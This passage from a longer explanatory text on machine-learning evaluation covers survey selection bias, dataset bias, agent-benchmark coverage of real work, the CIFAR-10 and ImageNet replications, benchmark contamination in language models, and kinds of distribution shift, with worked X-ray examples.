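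Part of the error came from who answered. Even after weighting, the Facebook survey underrepresented people without a four-year degree by nearly 20 points, and those people were less likely to have had the vaccine. But the Census survey adjusted for education and race and still overestimated uptake by more than 10 points in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one Axios–Ipsos wave by age and gender alone, to imitate the Facebook survey's adjustments. The reweighted wave overestimated uptake by 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey at the time, which suggests that recruitment mattered more than weighting. Ipsos had recruited its panel from a list of postal addresses and given tablets and internet access to members who had none. Two of three other small or medium surveys also missed the CDC's figures, so a small sample did not in itself make a survey accurate.

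The Facebook survey's designers accepted that it overestimated uptake but disputed the criticism of its quality. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to an early version of the study, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) said they had built the survey to detect trends and local outbreaks, for which many responses from each area are needed and a steady bias is acceptable. They simulated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people in late March and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer, whereas a random sample of nine people could not rank 50 states at all. They also objected that calculating ρ from the total error mixes selection with other problems, such as inaccurate answers.

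The final *Nature* article partly supports them. The correlation between the Facebook survey's ranking of states and the CDC's rose from 0.31 in March to 0.78 in May, so by May the survey ranked the states fairly well. However, its overestimate of national uptake grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it also exaggerated how fast uptake was rising.

### How selections multiply

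Machine learning datasets usually pass through several selections, few of them random. Collectors start with what is online or in an archive they can reach. They favour cases that annotators can label quickly and tasks that a program can score easily. Filters then remove whatever looks damaged, ambiguous or off-topic. Each step may have a good reason (ambiguous images, for example, tend to have unreliable labels), but the effects of these selections multiply.

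Suppose one in five of the country's X-rays is hard to read. The classifier misreads 35% of the hard images and 10% of the easy ones, so its error on the target is 15%. If an easy image is twice as likely as a hard one to be in an archive the company can use, the ratio of easy to hard images rises from 4:1 to 8:1. The company then keeps only images on which two radiologists agree. If an easy image is three times as likely to pass this filter, the ratio reaches 24:1. Hard images now make up 4% of the collection, and the classifier's error on the collection is 11%.

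These two steps produced the 4-point selection gap from the first section. A random split into training and test images would not reveal the gap, but a log of the number and kind of images each step removed would at least help narrow down its source.

### Telling datasets apart

The way images are selected for a dataset can give them patterns that a classifier can learn. If several datasets were random samples of the same photographs, no classifier could do better than guessing, on average, at naming the dataset a new image came from. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011) with 12 image datasets in wide use at the time. Their classifier named the right dataset for 39% of images, compared with about 8% for guessing.

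Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He returned to the experiment in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) with three much larger and more varied collections. YFCC consists of material from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp contain captioned images gathered from across the web and filtered in different ways. A neural network identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with about 45% for human volunteers and 33% for guessing. The network still did far better than chance when Liu and He blurred the images or added noise, so fine details such as compression marks are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

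These experiments show that the collections differ and that greater size and variety had not made them interchangeable. They do not measure the selection gap. A classifier can recognise a dataset by its larger share of outdoor scenes, but that share changes a model's score only if the model does better or worse on outdoor scenes. The experiments also cannot identify the best proxy for a given target population, because a classifier could separate a perfectly representative sample from a badly skewed one without showing which was which.

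### Agent benchmarks and the labour market

Tests of AI agents can be compared with an outside standard, the work that people do. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the US labour market. They used O\*NET, a government database of occupations and the activities each involves, and official figures on employment and pay for 1,016 occupations.

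Many benchmark tasks closely resemble one another, so the researchers sampled 10,288 of them. The language model GPT-5 matched each task to entries in two hierarchies. One covers domains of work, from 23 broad job families down to particular occupations, and the other covers skills, such as getting information or working with computers.

Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks, although these occupations account for only 7.6% of US employment. Other fields in which most work is already digital received very little attention:

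| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The last column gives shares of 19,179 mapped examples. That number is larger than the sample, presumably because one task could count towards several families.

The benchmarks also concentrated on two skills, getting information and working with computers. When Wang and colleagues weighted each occupation by the importance of each skill, these two accounted for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment. Dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs, hardly appeared. Benchmarks with more tasks did not necessarily cover more domains. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domain categories, while GDPval covers 47.8% with 220 tasks.

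Even a task from the right field may be a simplified fragment of the job. Of the sampled tasks, 27% required only one skill. Wang and colleagues also measured complexity by dividing agents' recorded work into steps, and found few benchmark tasks of more than six steps outside computing, business and office work. Even in software engineering, where agents did comparatively well, their success rates fell sharply as tasks became more complex. A score on short tasks is therefore likely to overstate how well agents would do on longer ones.

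Wang and colleagues attribute much of the imbalance to convenience. Benchmark makers favour work they can describe in a written instruction and check automatically. A program can test code in seconds, but the results of a manager's decision may take months to appear and still be open to dispute.

Whether employment is the right standard depends on the claim. It suits a claim about how much of the country's work agents could do. Employment weighted by pay better suits a claim about economic value, and Wang and colleagues found management underrepresented by that measure too. A company selling a coding agent needs neither measure. Total employment also includes much physical work that software agents cannot do, so 7.6% probably understates computing's share of the work they could do. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that better programming could speed up work in many other fields.

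The researchers' choices also affect the benchmark side of the comparison. They took about 300 tasks from most of the larger benchmarks, however many each contained, so the shares depend more on how many benchmarks address a field than on how many tasks exist. They also left out single-step tests, some of which cover parts of the neglected fields. Developers do not normally combine all 43 benchmarks into one score, so the imbalance is mainly a reason to doubt that progress on popular benchmarks means progress on work in general.

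Sorting tasks with a language model introduces its own errors. GPT-5 gave no domain for 8.0% of examples and an invalid one for 0.8%. In a check of 90 examples, the model's agreement rate with two human annotators was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. An appendix reports rates of 92% and 93% from a different check, with three annotators and 20 examples from each benchmark. The annotators judged the model's answers instead of sorting the tasks themselves, which may have made them more likely to agree.

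Disagreements often arose over vague tasks. An instruction to build a music recommendation system could belong to media, because of its subject, or to computing, because of the work involved. Classification errors matter most for small categories. If GPT-5 had missed a management element in one in 100 of the other examples, management's share would be 2.4% rather than 1.4%, still far below computing's.

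The 88% figure for management is harder to interpret. It comes from a second language model, which had to label each occupational task as either digital or physical. Much of what managers do, such as settling a dispute between colleagues, fits neither label well. If the model labelled such tasks digital because they involve no manual labour, the figure overstates how much of a manager's job a software agent could attempt.

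## Do results hold when a dataset is built again?

One way to learn how much a score depends on the particular images in a test set is to collect a second test set by the same procedure. If the procedure fully determined the source distribution, a model's two scores would differ only by sampling error. When researchers built second test sets for two well-known image benchmarks, every model's accuracy fell by more than sampling error could explain, but the models' ranking barely changed.

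### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns, and paid students to pick out pictures that matched their labels. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, traced each CIFAR-10 image back to its search word and drew new pictures for the same words in the same proportions. The proportions matter because a class may contain a different mix of images than its name suggests. The most common search word for "airplane", for instance, was "stealth bomber". One member of the team did the students' job and selected about 9,000 candidates, and another checked the selection, as the original researchers had done. From the images that passed, the team drew a test set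 of 2,000, leaving out near-copies of images already in CIFAR-10.

Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 images on which most researchers report their scores. The original makers had found these images on Flickr and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, whether each one matched its category. The team did the same with Flickr images from a similar period, and showed each image to at least ten workers. They called the share of workers who accepted an image its selection frequency. They picked ten new images per category, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the old ones.

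Finally, they ran published models on both versions of each test set. The table shows a few of the results.

| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model (2018) | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Weakest model, without deep learning | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 points |
| ImageNet | Best model (2018) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
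| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 points |
| ImageNet | AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, while the margins of error on the new test sets were only about 1 point. When models were allowed five guesses per ImageNet image, the best model's accuracy fell from 96% to 90%. Winners of the yearly ImageNet competition scored 89% on this measure in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equalled about five years of progress.

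With chance ruled out, Recht and colleagues considered two explanations. Researchers might have overfitted their models to the old test images by using them repeatedly, or the new images might differ slightly from the old ones.

### How reusing a test set can inflate a score

Reusing a test set can raise a score even if nobody trains on its images. Suppose a developer builds 100 X-ray classifiers, each with a true error of 10%, and tests them on the same 1,000 images. Their test errors will scatter around 10% with a standard error of 0.95 points, and the lowest will typically be about 7.6%. If the developer publishes only that classifier, its reported error will be about 2.4 points too low.

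The inflation can be much worse when test results guide the next attempt. A developer who knows nothing about X-rays could submit 1,000 classifiers that label images at random. About half will get slightly more than 50% of the test images right. The developer keeps these, reverses every answer of the others, and lets all 1,000 vote on each image. The majority will be right on about 79% of the test images but only 50% of new ones, because the developer has learned only which random guesses happened to fit the test.

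By 2019 researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost ten years, and many suspected that scores had drifted upwards in this way. Choosing the luckiest of many models could not explain the whole drop. On a test set of 50,000 images, even the highest-scoring of a million equally accurate models would typically score less than a percentage point above its true accuracy. But this calculation does not cover repeated tuning in response to test results.

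Recht and colleagues looked for a pattern across models instead. Later models had been through more rounds of selection on the same test images. If overfitting were the cause, the later models' gains on the old images should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. The opposite happened. In percentage points, the results closely followed two straight lines:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

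ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on the original ImageNet images came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 came with about 1.7. The CIFAR-10 slope is probably steeper in part because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a nearly perfect model has few points left to gain on the original images. But overfitting would still have flattened the line between original and new accuracy among the newest models, and this did not happen.

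This evidence does not rule out a penalty of the same size for every model. Testing for that would require images from the original collection that nobody had used, and Recht and colleagues knew of none. They suggested that makers of future benchmarks keep a second test set hidden for several years.

They also offered two possible reasons why heavy reuse of test sets had done little visible harm. Researchers may in effect have followed a rule like that of the Ladder, an algorithm by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt that protects competitions by restricting what entrants learn from the test set. Or the models may have been too similar for any to score much higher than the others by luck, since neural networks tested on CIFAR-10 shared many of their errors. The experiments did not favour either explanation.

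### Slightly harder images

That left a difference between the images, but it was hard to find. About 8% of the original CIFAR-10 test images were near-copies of training images, and models got almost all of these right, but removing them would lower a score of 93% only to about 92.4%. Retuning one model raised its accuracy on the new images from 85.3% to 85.8% at best. Recht and colleagues also trained neural networks to tell old test images from new ones. The best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing, though this was a weak test because it used only 3,200 training images. In the earlier experiments, networks easily named the dataset an image came from, whereas here they could hardly distinguish the two test sets, even though models' scores on them differed by several points.

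For ImageNet, the team built two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr images, using different rules for selection frequency. They removed wrongly labelled images from all three sets by hand.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Accept images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
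| Take the ten most-selected images in each category | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing one step of data cleaning moved the average score by 14 points, about as much as the whole spread in accuracy among the neural networks that came after AlexNet. But the original images had an average selection frequency of 71% in the same exercise, so by this measure the matched images were no harder than the originals, and the drop of almost 12 points remained unexplained.

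Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the accuracy drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test set to noise in matching new images to old ones by workers' votes. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept an image. ImageNet's makers had discarded doubtful images, but the new Flickr pool contained many, and a doubtful image will sometimes get eight votes out of ten by luck. Pairing an old image that got eight votes with a new one that got eight therefore tends to pair a clearer image with a less clear one. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with coins that always land heads. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair ones that landed heads each time, the two groups will look identical, but the fair coins will still land tails about half the time on later flips.

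They illustrate the size of the effect with a simple model in which the true selection frequencies in the raw pool follow a bell-like distribution centred on 50%. If ten workers judge each image, the "matched" set is equivalent to a mixture in which 29% of images come straight from the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would reduce this to 9%.

Engstrom and colleagues then showed each real image to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for this difference, they estimated that 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. Most of the drop therefore came from an error that Recht and colleagues had made in replicating the dataset, despite unusual care.

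However, the new images were not noticeably harder for trained people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five human labellers, all members of the research team. The labellers trained on other ImageNet images and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, then labelled 1,000 images from each set in random order. About a fifth of ImageNet images have more than one correct label (a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse), so the team accepted any correct answer.

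The human labellers' accuracy differed by less than 1 point between the two sets, while the models lost 5 to 8 points on the new one. The best labeller scored 97.3% on the old images and 96.5% on the new, and one labeller did slightly better on the new images. Even a model pretrained on a billion Instagram images fell from 95.5% to 89.6%. With 1,000 images per set, a small loss for humans could have gone unnoticed, but a loss as large as the models' would have been detected.

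These results are compatible with those of Engstrom and colleagues. The new images may be slightly less typical, so that hurried workers hesitate and models fail, but people who have studied the categories can still work out the correct label. If so, the original accuracy figures measured how models did on images that people had found especially easy to recognise.

### The line between old and new accuracy

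In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that these straight-line relationships were common (this is not the Miller who proposed error bars for language models). They trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on data like their training data with their accuracy on different data, including rebuilt test sets, satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new cameras.

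They plotted accuracies on a probit scale, which converts each percentage to a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, straight lines fitted the results very closely. R², the share of the variation in new accuracy that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for one rebuild of CIFAR-10, 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for the satellite images. Decades-old methods lay on the same line as modern neural networks. Training for longer, or on more images of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it. Wildlife photographs were a partial exception. Models that had first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from the rest, and among models without this training R² was only 0.536.

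Recht and colleagues had already sketched how such a line could arise. Give each image a difficulty and each model a skill s, and let the chance of a right answer be Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back to a percentage. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so accuracy on one set is a linear function of accuracy on the other. Suppose σ is 1 for both sets and average difficulty rises from 0 to 0.5. Accuracy then falls from 92% to 86% for a model with a skill of 2, and from 76% to 64% for a model with a skill of 1. The better model loses fewer points even though the images change in the same way for both.

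This account assumes that the same images are hard for all models. It fails when models with similar scores rely on different clues and one of those clues stops working. Miller and colleagues found this in Camelyon17, a set of images of breast cancer tissue from several hospitals. Among models that were right on 95% of images from the hospitals they had trained on, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the relation.

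The line relating accuracy on the original distribution to accuracy on a new one can even slope downwards. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments in which models were trained on coloured digits whose colour often gave away the label, then tested on images in which colour was a less reliable clue. Models that did better on the original distribution also did better on the new one when few training labels were wrong, but did worse when many were. The same reversal appeared in satellite images with noisy labels, but only when models were trained until they fitted the wrong labels too.

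Colour in this experiment is a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps on one dataset and misleads on another. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that learns to call any animal on green grass a cow, because its training photographs show cows on pasture and camels on sand. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, challenge the linear relation's apparent implication that such shortcuts rarely matter in practice. They worked out the conditions under which a change in the data would expose a shortcut, and showed that the linear relation disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks they audited still showed the relation, so they don't expose shortcuts, just as new photographs of cows on grass wouldn't reveal that the model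 relies on the grass.

Averages can also hide failures within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched popular test sets for groups of images on which models with higher original accuracy did worse. Some of these groups contained more than half of the test set. A search through many images will always find some that fit the pattern by chance, so the size of the groups and the features their images shared are stronger evidence. Neither paper establishes how often changes in the data after a model's release are of the harmful kind. But a close correlation between original and new accuracy on a standard benchmark is poor evidence that a model will be safe from them.

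Benchmarks that do target shortcuts may still rank methods for making models less dependent on shortcuts differently. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found only a mild correlation between methods' results on two popular benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA, and a negative one between Waterbirds and a third, NICO++. The best method on Waterbirds could easily be a poor one on NICO++.

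### Do rankings carry over when scores do not?

Rebuilding ImageNet barely changed the ranking of models, although their accuracies changed a great deal. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested whether the ranking would also hold on a dataset made as different as possible. ImageNot is on the same scale as the ImageNet benchmark, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images per category, but the two share no categories. An automatic process chose the images from a web collection by their captions, and nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A classifier could tell images from the two datasets apart 97% of the time.

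Salaudeen and Hardt trained nine well-known architectures (designs for neural networks) from scratch on ImageNot. The oldest was AlexNet, from 2012, and the newest dated from the early 2020s. The researchers fixed the tuning rules in advance and gave every architecture the same budget, so that they couldn't keep tuning the models until the expected ranking appeared. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracies were lower, at about 40% to 60% instead of 57% to 85%, but the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

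They conclude that model rankings replicate while accuracy figures do not, and that a benchmark should mainly provide reliable rankings. On this view, a drop in accuracy on new data matters much less than critics of ImageNet have supposed, at least for judging progress in model design.

Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), had reached a less encouraging result. They took 19 architectures already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned each one (trained it further) on six datasets collected for practical purposes. The table shows how many points accuracy on these datasets changed with each additional point of ImageNet accuracy, among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet.

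| Task | Gain per extra ImageNet point |
|---|---|
| Classifying proteins in cell images | 0.29 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 |
| Detecting melanoma, a skin cancer | 0.05 |
| Identifying diseases of cassava leaves | 0.02 |
| Grading eye disease caused by diabetes | 0.01 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.00 |

On four of the six tasks, a ten-point gain on ImageNet brought a gain of half a point or less. Even on the other two, the correlation was weak, at 0.26 for the protein task and 0.17 for the animal task.

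The line for the satellite images may be flat because the task is too easy to separate good models from very good ones, since even weak models exceeded 98%. The eye disease task left room for improvement, but newer ImageNet architectures did not raise scores on it. Adding altered copies of the training images raised one model's score by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with clinicians. Fang and colleagues also compared their results with a public competition, where the best entries scored higher still.

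The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Salaudeen and Hardt compared a few landmark designs separated by large gaps. Fang and colleagues also saw a clear upward trend when they included weak models, but it mostly disappeared among the strong ones. ImageNot holds a million web photographs of things with common names, whereas the practical datasets hold between about 3,000 and 46,000 training images each, and several of these datasets cover subjects that seldom appear in ordinary photographs. The methods also differed, since fine-tuning measures how useful a trained model is as a starting point, while training from scratch measures how well a design learns. Rankings therefore replicate best between designs that differ a lot, on data that resemble web photographs, so a hospital choosing between two recent models for retina scans would learn little from their order on ImageNet.

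Speech recognition shows the same difference between broad and fine rankings. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares 21 systems on 50 languages and tests the ranking by redrawing the test data 5,000 times. When the analysis redrew only the speakers, 201 of the 210 pairs of systems kept their order in at least 97.5% of draws. When it redrew the languages as well, 183 did. The pairs that fell below this standard were all within four places of each other in the ranking. Since every draw came from the same 50 languages, the test cannot show whether the ranking would hold for languages unlike them.

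### Language models and leaked questions

Salaudeen and Hardt could give every architecture the same training images, but companies train language models on different collections of text. Most of this text comes from the web, and it may include the test questions, a problem researchers call contamination. This differs from the overfitting that Recht and colleagues looked for, because a contaminated model was trained on the questions and perhaps their answers, whereas reusing a test set affects a model only through what developers learn from the scores.

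Suppose a benchmark has 500 questions and 100 of them appeared in a model's training text. The model answers 95% of the leaked questions correctly and 60% of the others, so it scores 67%. A second model, whose training text contained none of the questions, scores 65%. On new questions of the same difficulty, the first model would score 60% and the second 65%, so the leak has reversed their ranking. Contamination can therefore distort rankings as well as scores, particularly when some developers filter their training text more thoroughly than others.

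The natural way to check for a leak is to write new questions in the style of the old ones, much as Recht and colleagues collected new images. Models may score lower on the new questions because the old ones leaked or because the new ones are harder. Comparing many models helps to separate the two causes. Harder questions should lower all models' scores in a regular pattern, while a leak should cause a drop only for models trained on the old questions.

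In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, giving contamination as one of its reasons. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) that OpenAI found models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Contamination raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the two effects could partly cancel in the total. Together they could also distort rankings, because a model that has memorised the published solution can pass a faulty test that would reject a different correct solution. Using new problems would remove the contamination, but correct solutions could still be rejected unless the tests were also improved.

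A developer can also raise a benchmark score without leaking test questions into the training data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method of choosing training documents that resemble a benchmark's published practice questions, after removing material that overlaps with the test. In trials with more than 500 models, other methods needed 1.8 to 2.8 times as much computing power to match the results. But the models that did best on the targeted benchmarks were weaker at other tasks. Models whose training documents were chosen to match 39 other, more varied benchmarks remained competitive on the original ones. Checking for leaked questions would not show which of these two approaches had produced a high score.

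The ranking of language models trained on different kinds of text can also depend on the test. *Register Always Matters* (2025) trained separate models on different kinds of writing, such as news, stories and instructions. The model trained on how-to instructions beat almost all the others on PIQA and HellaSwag, two tests of everyday reasoning, while the one trained on narrative did well on other tests. The models trained on song lyrics and poetry, machine-translated text and persuasive writing did poorly on every test. As with the image models, large differences in quality persisted across tests, but the order of the better models often changed.

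*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) examines rankings of language models built from head-to-head comparisons. Dividing the comparisons by language and task produced much more decisive preferences between models than dividing them at random or by time of day. This suggests that a single overall ranking averages the preferences of users who would be better served by different models.

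Some of the disagreement between tests disappears when every model gets the same preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a way to give each model practice on a type of task before scoring it, without a training set. Model rankings on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, differed considerably before practice and were much closer afterwards, which suggests that familiarity with the type of question had caused part of the difference. The ranking after practice is probably the better guide for a researcher comparing how well models can learn, but someone who will use a model exactly as released still needs the ranking before practice, on tasks like their own.

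## In what ways can data shift, and what does each do to a score?

Recht and colleagues tried to make their new test sets match the originals in every respect. But after a model's release, hospitals replace their scanners, diseases spread, and doctors revise their definitions. These changes affect a score in different ways, and some cannot be detected from the inputs.

### Two ways to split a distribution

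The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of every combination of input X and label Y. It can be split into two factors in either of two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

For X-rays, P(X) is how often each kind of image occurs, and P(Y | X) is the chance of disease given the image. In the second version, P(Y) is how common the disease is, and P(X | Y) describes how images of sick and healthy patients look. The three standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

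| Type | What changes | What stays the same | What unlabelled inputs can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y \| X) | That the inputs have changed |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X \| Y) | Usually that the inputs have changed, but not why |
| Concept shift | P(Y \| X) | P(X), in the purest case | Nothing, if P(X) stays the same |

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, pass on a rule of thumb for choosing between covariate shift and label shift. Covariate shift is the more natural assumption when the input causes the output, as when someone predicts a harvest from rainfall. Label shift is more natural when the output causes the input, as when a disease causes shadows on an X-ray. An outbreak makes pneumonia more common but doesn't change how it looks on an X-ray.

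The types overlap, because label shift usually changes P(Y | X) as well. During an epidemic, for example, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia. It helps to keep the term "concept shift" for changes in P(Y | X) that a new rate of disease can't explain alone.

### A different mix of inputs

Suppose an X-ray classifier is right on 95% of images of patients who can stand at the machine and 70% of images taken at the bedside. Bedside images make up 20% of the test set. The hospital then expands its intensive care unit, and the share of bedside images rises to 50%.

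accuracy in the test = 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

accuracy in use = 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70% = 82.5%

The classifier is as accurate as before on each kind of image. The score fell by 7.5 points, which is the change in the mix (30 points) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the groups (25 points). A shift towards standing patients would have raised the score. If the classifier had been equally accurate on both groups, neither shift would have changed the score.

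If accuracy within each group stays the same, overall accuracy will stay between 70% and 95%, whatever the mix of the two groups. This guarantee no longer holds if the hospital starts to admit children and the test set contained none. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which means that any input that can occur in use must also be possible in the source distribution.

This shift is easy to notice, because the hospital can count bedside images without knowing who is ill. But Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, point out that no statistical test can verify that it is purely a covariate shift without labels from the new setting. Those labels are needed to check whether the same image still implies the same chance of disease.

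### A rarer disease

In the original X-ray example, 20% of patients had the disease, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. Suppose the company now sells it for screening healthy adults, of whom only 2% have the disease. If sick and healthy lungs look the same as before, both rates stay at 90%, and 1,000 images give these results:

| | Marked positive | Marked negative | Total |
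|---|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Disease absent | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is still (18 + 882) / 1,000 = 90%. But only 18 of the 116 flagged images, about 16%, show the disease, compared with 180 of 260, or 69%, in the original test. A doctor who trusted the flags would now be wrong about five times out of six. A program that marked every image negative would be 98% accurate.

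Accuracy stayed the same only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal. In general:

accuracy = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 92.5%, accuracy would also start at 90%, but it would rise to 92.3% in screening, even though a flagged person would again be much less likely to have the condition than before.

Label shift can be detected in unlabelled data, since the share of flagged images falls from 26% to 11.6%. Lipton and colleagues prove that if P(X | Y) is fixed and the classifier distinguishes the classes at all, the mix of its outputs changes if and only if the mix of true labels does. The result depends on P(X | Y) staying fixed. If prevalence had stayed at 20% but a new scanner had made the disease so faint that sensitivity fell to 18%, the classifier would flag 36 sick patients and 80 healthy ones,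 again 116 in 1,000. Accuracy would be 75.6% instead of 90%, but the number of flags would not distinguish this case from label shift.

In a similar example from Lipton and colleagues, a clinic trains a pneumonia classifier in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. For months it flags about 0.1% of patients, but in January it flags 5%. If the cause is an outbreak, the true rate may be even higher than 5%, because a model trained when pneumonia was rare will tend to underestimate its probability in doubtful cases. But without an assumption about what has stayed the same, the clinic can't tell from unlabelled X-rays whether there is an outbreak at all.

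### A new rule for the same images

Suppose the patients and scanners stay the same, but a medical association narrows its definition of the disease. Of the 200 patients in the original test who had the disease, 50 with mild signs no longer meet the definition. The classifier had marked 45 of those 50 positive.

Those 45 correct answers become wrong, and the 5 misses become correct. Correct answers fall from 900 to 860, so accuracy drops from 90% to 86%. The share of flagged images that show the disease falls from 69% to 52%.

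Unlabelled data can't reveal the change in definition, because the images and the classifier's 260 flags stay the same. Rerunning the old test will again give 90%, since the stored labels still follow the old definition. Someone would find the problem only by collecting new labels or learning of the change. Relabelling the old images under the new definition would fix the test set, but the classifier would still need adjusting.

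### Slow, sudden and seasonal change

The same three shifts can happen at different speeds. A new definition or scanner comes into use on a particular day, so a hospital that records such changes knows which test results to distrust.

Gradual change is harder to catch. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* lists several causes in medicine, including ageing populations, new treatments, different patient preferences and new ways of measuring and recording. Suppose a classifier's error starts at 10% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and the hospital labels 1,000 fresh images each month. The margin of error on the difference between one month's result and the original test is about 2.6 points, so the expected rise would take about 13 months to reach it. Pooling several months would give a more precise estimate, but it would be an estimate of the average error over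 a period in which the error was changing.

Gradual change does not always reduce accuracy. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes SPARRA, a score that estimates a Scottish patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year. Its developers applied one fixed model to patients' updated records at several later dates and found no significant loss of performance, although the patients were getting older and their predicted risks were rising. When they kept each patient's original score instead of recalculating it, the scores gradually became less accurate. The relation between records and risk had apparently changed much less than the records had.

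Seasonal shifts recur each year. Suppose a classifier detects pneumonia with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the pneumonia rate is 0.1% in August and 5% in January. Its accuracy is 90% in both months, but the share of its flags that are correct is about 1% in August and 32% in January. Calculating that share over the whole year would not give an accurate figure for either month.

### When the model causes the shift

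Some shifts happen because people act on a model's predictions. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it was about, and concluded that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought the idea into machine learning in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount Morgenstern's argument in a survey with the same main title.

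A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. When a platform expects people to like a video, it displays the video prominently, so more people watch it and the prediction comes true. A forecast of light traffic draws more drivers onto the road, so traffic is heavier than predicted.

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results from releasing a model θ. A developer who plans to replace the current model with a new one can then split the new model's error after release into two parts:

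error after release = error on current cases + (error on the cases the new model brings about − error on current cases)

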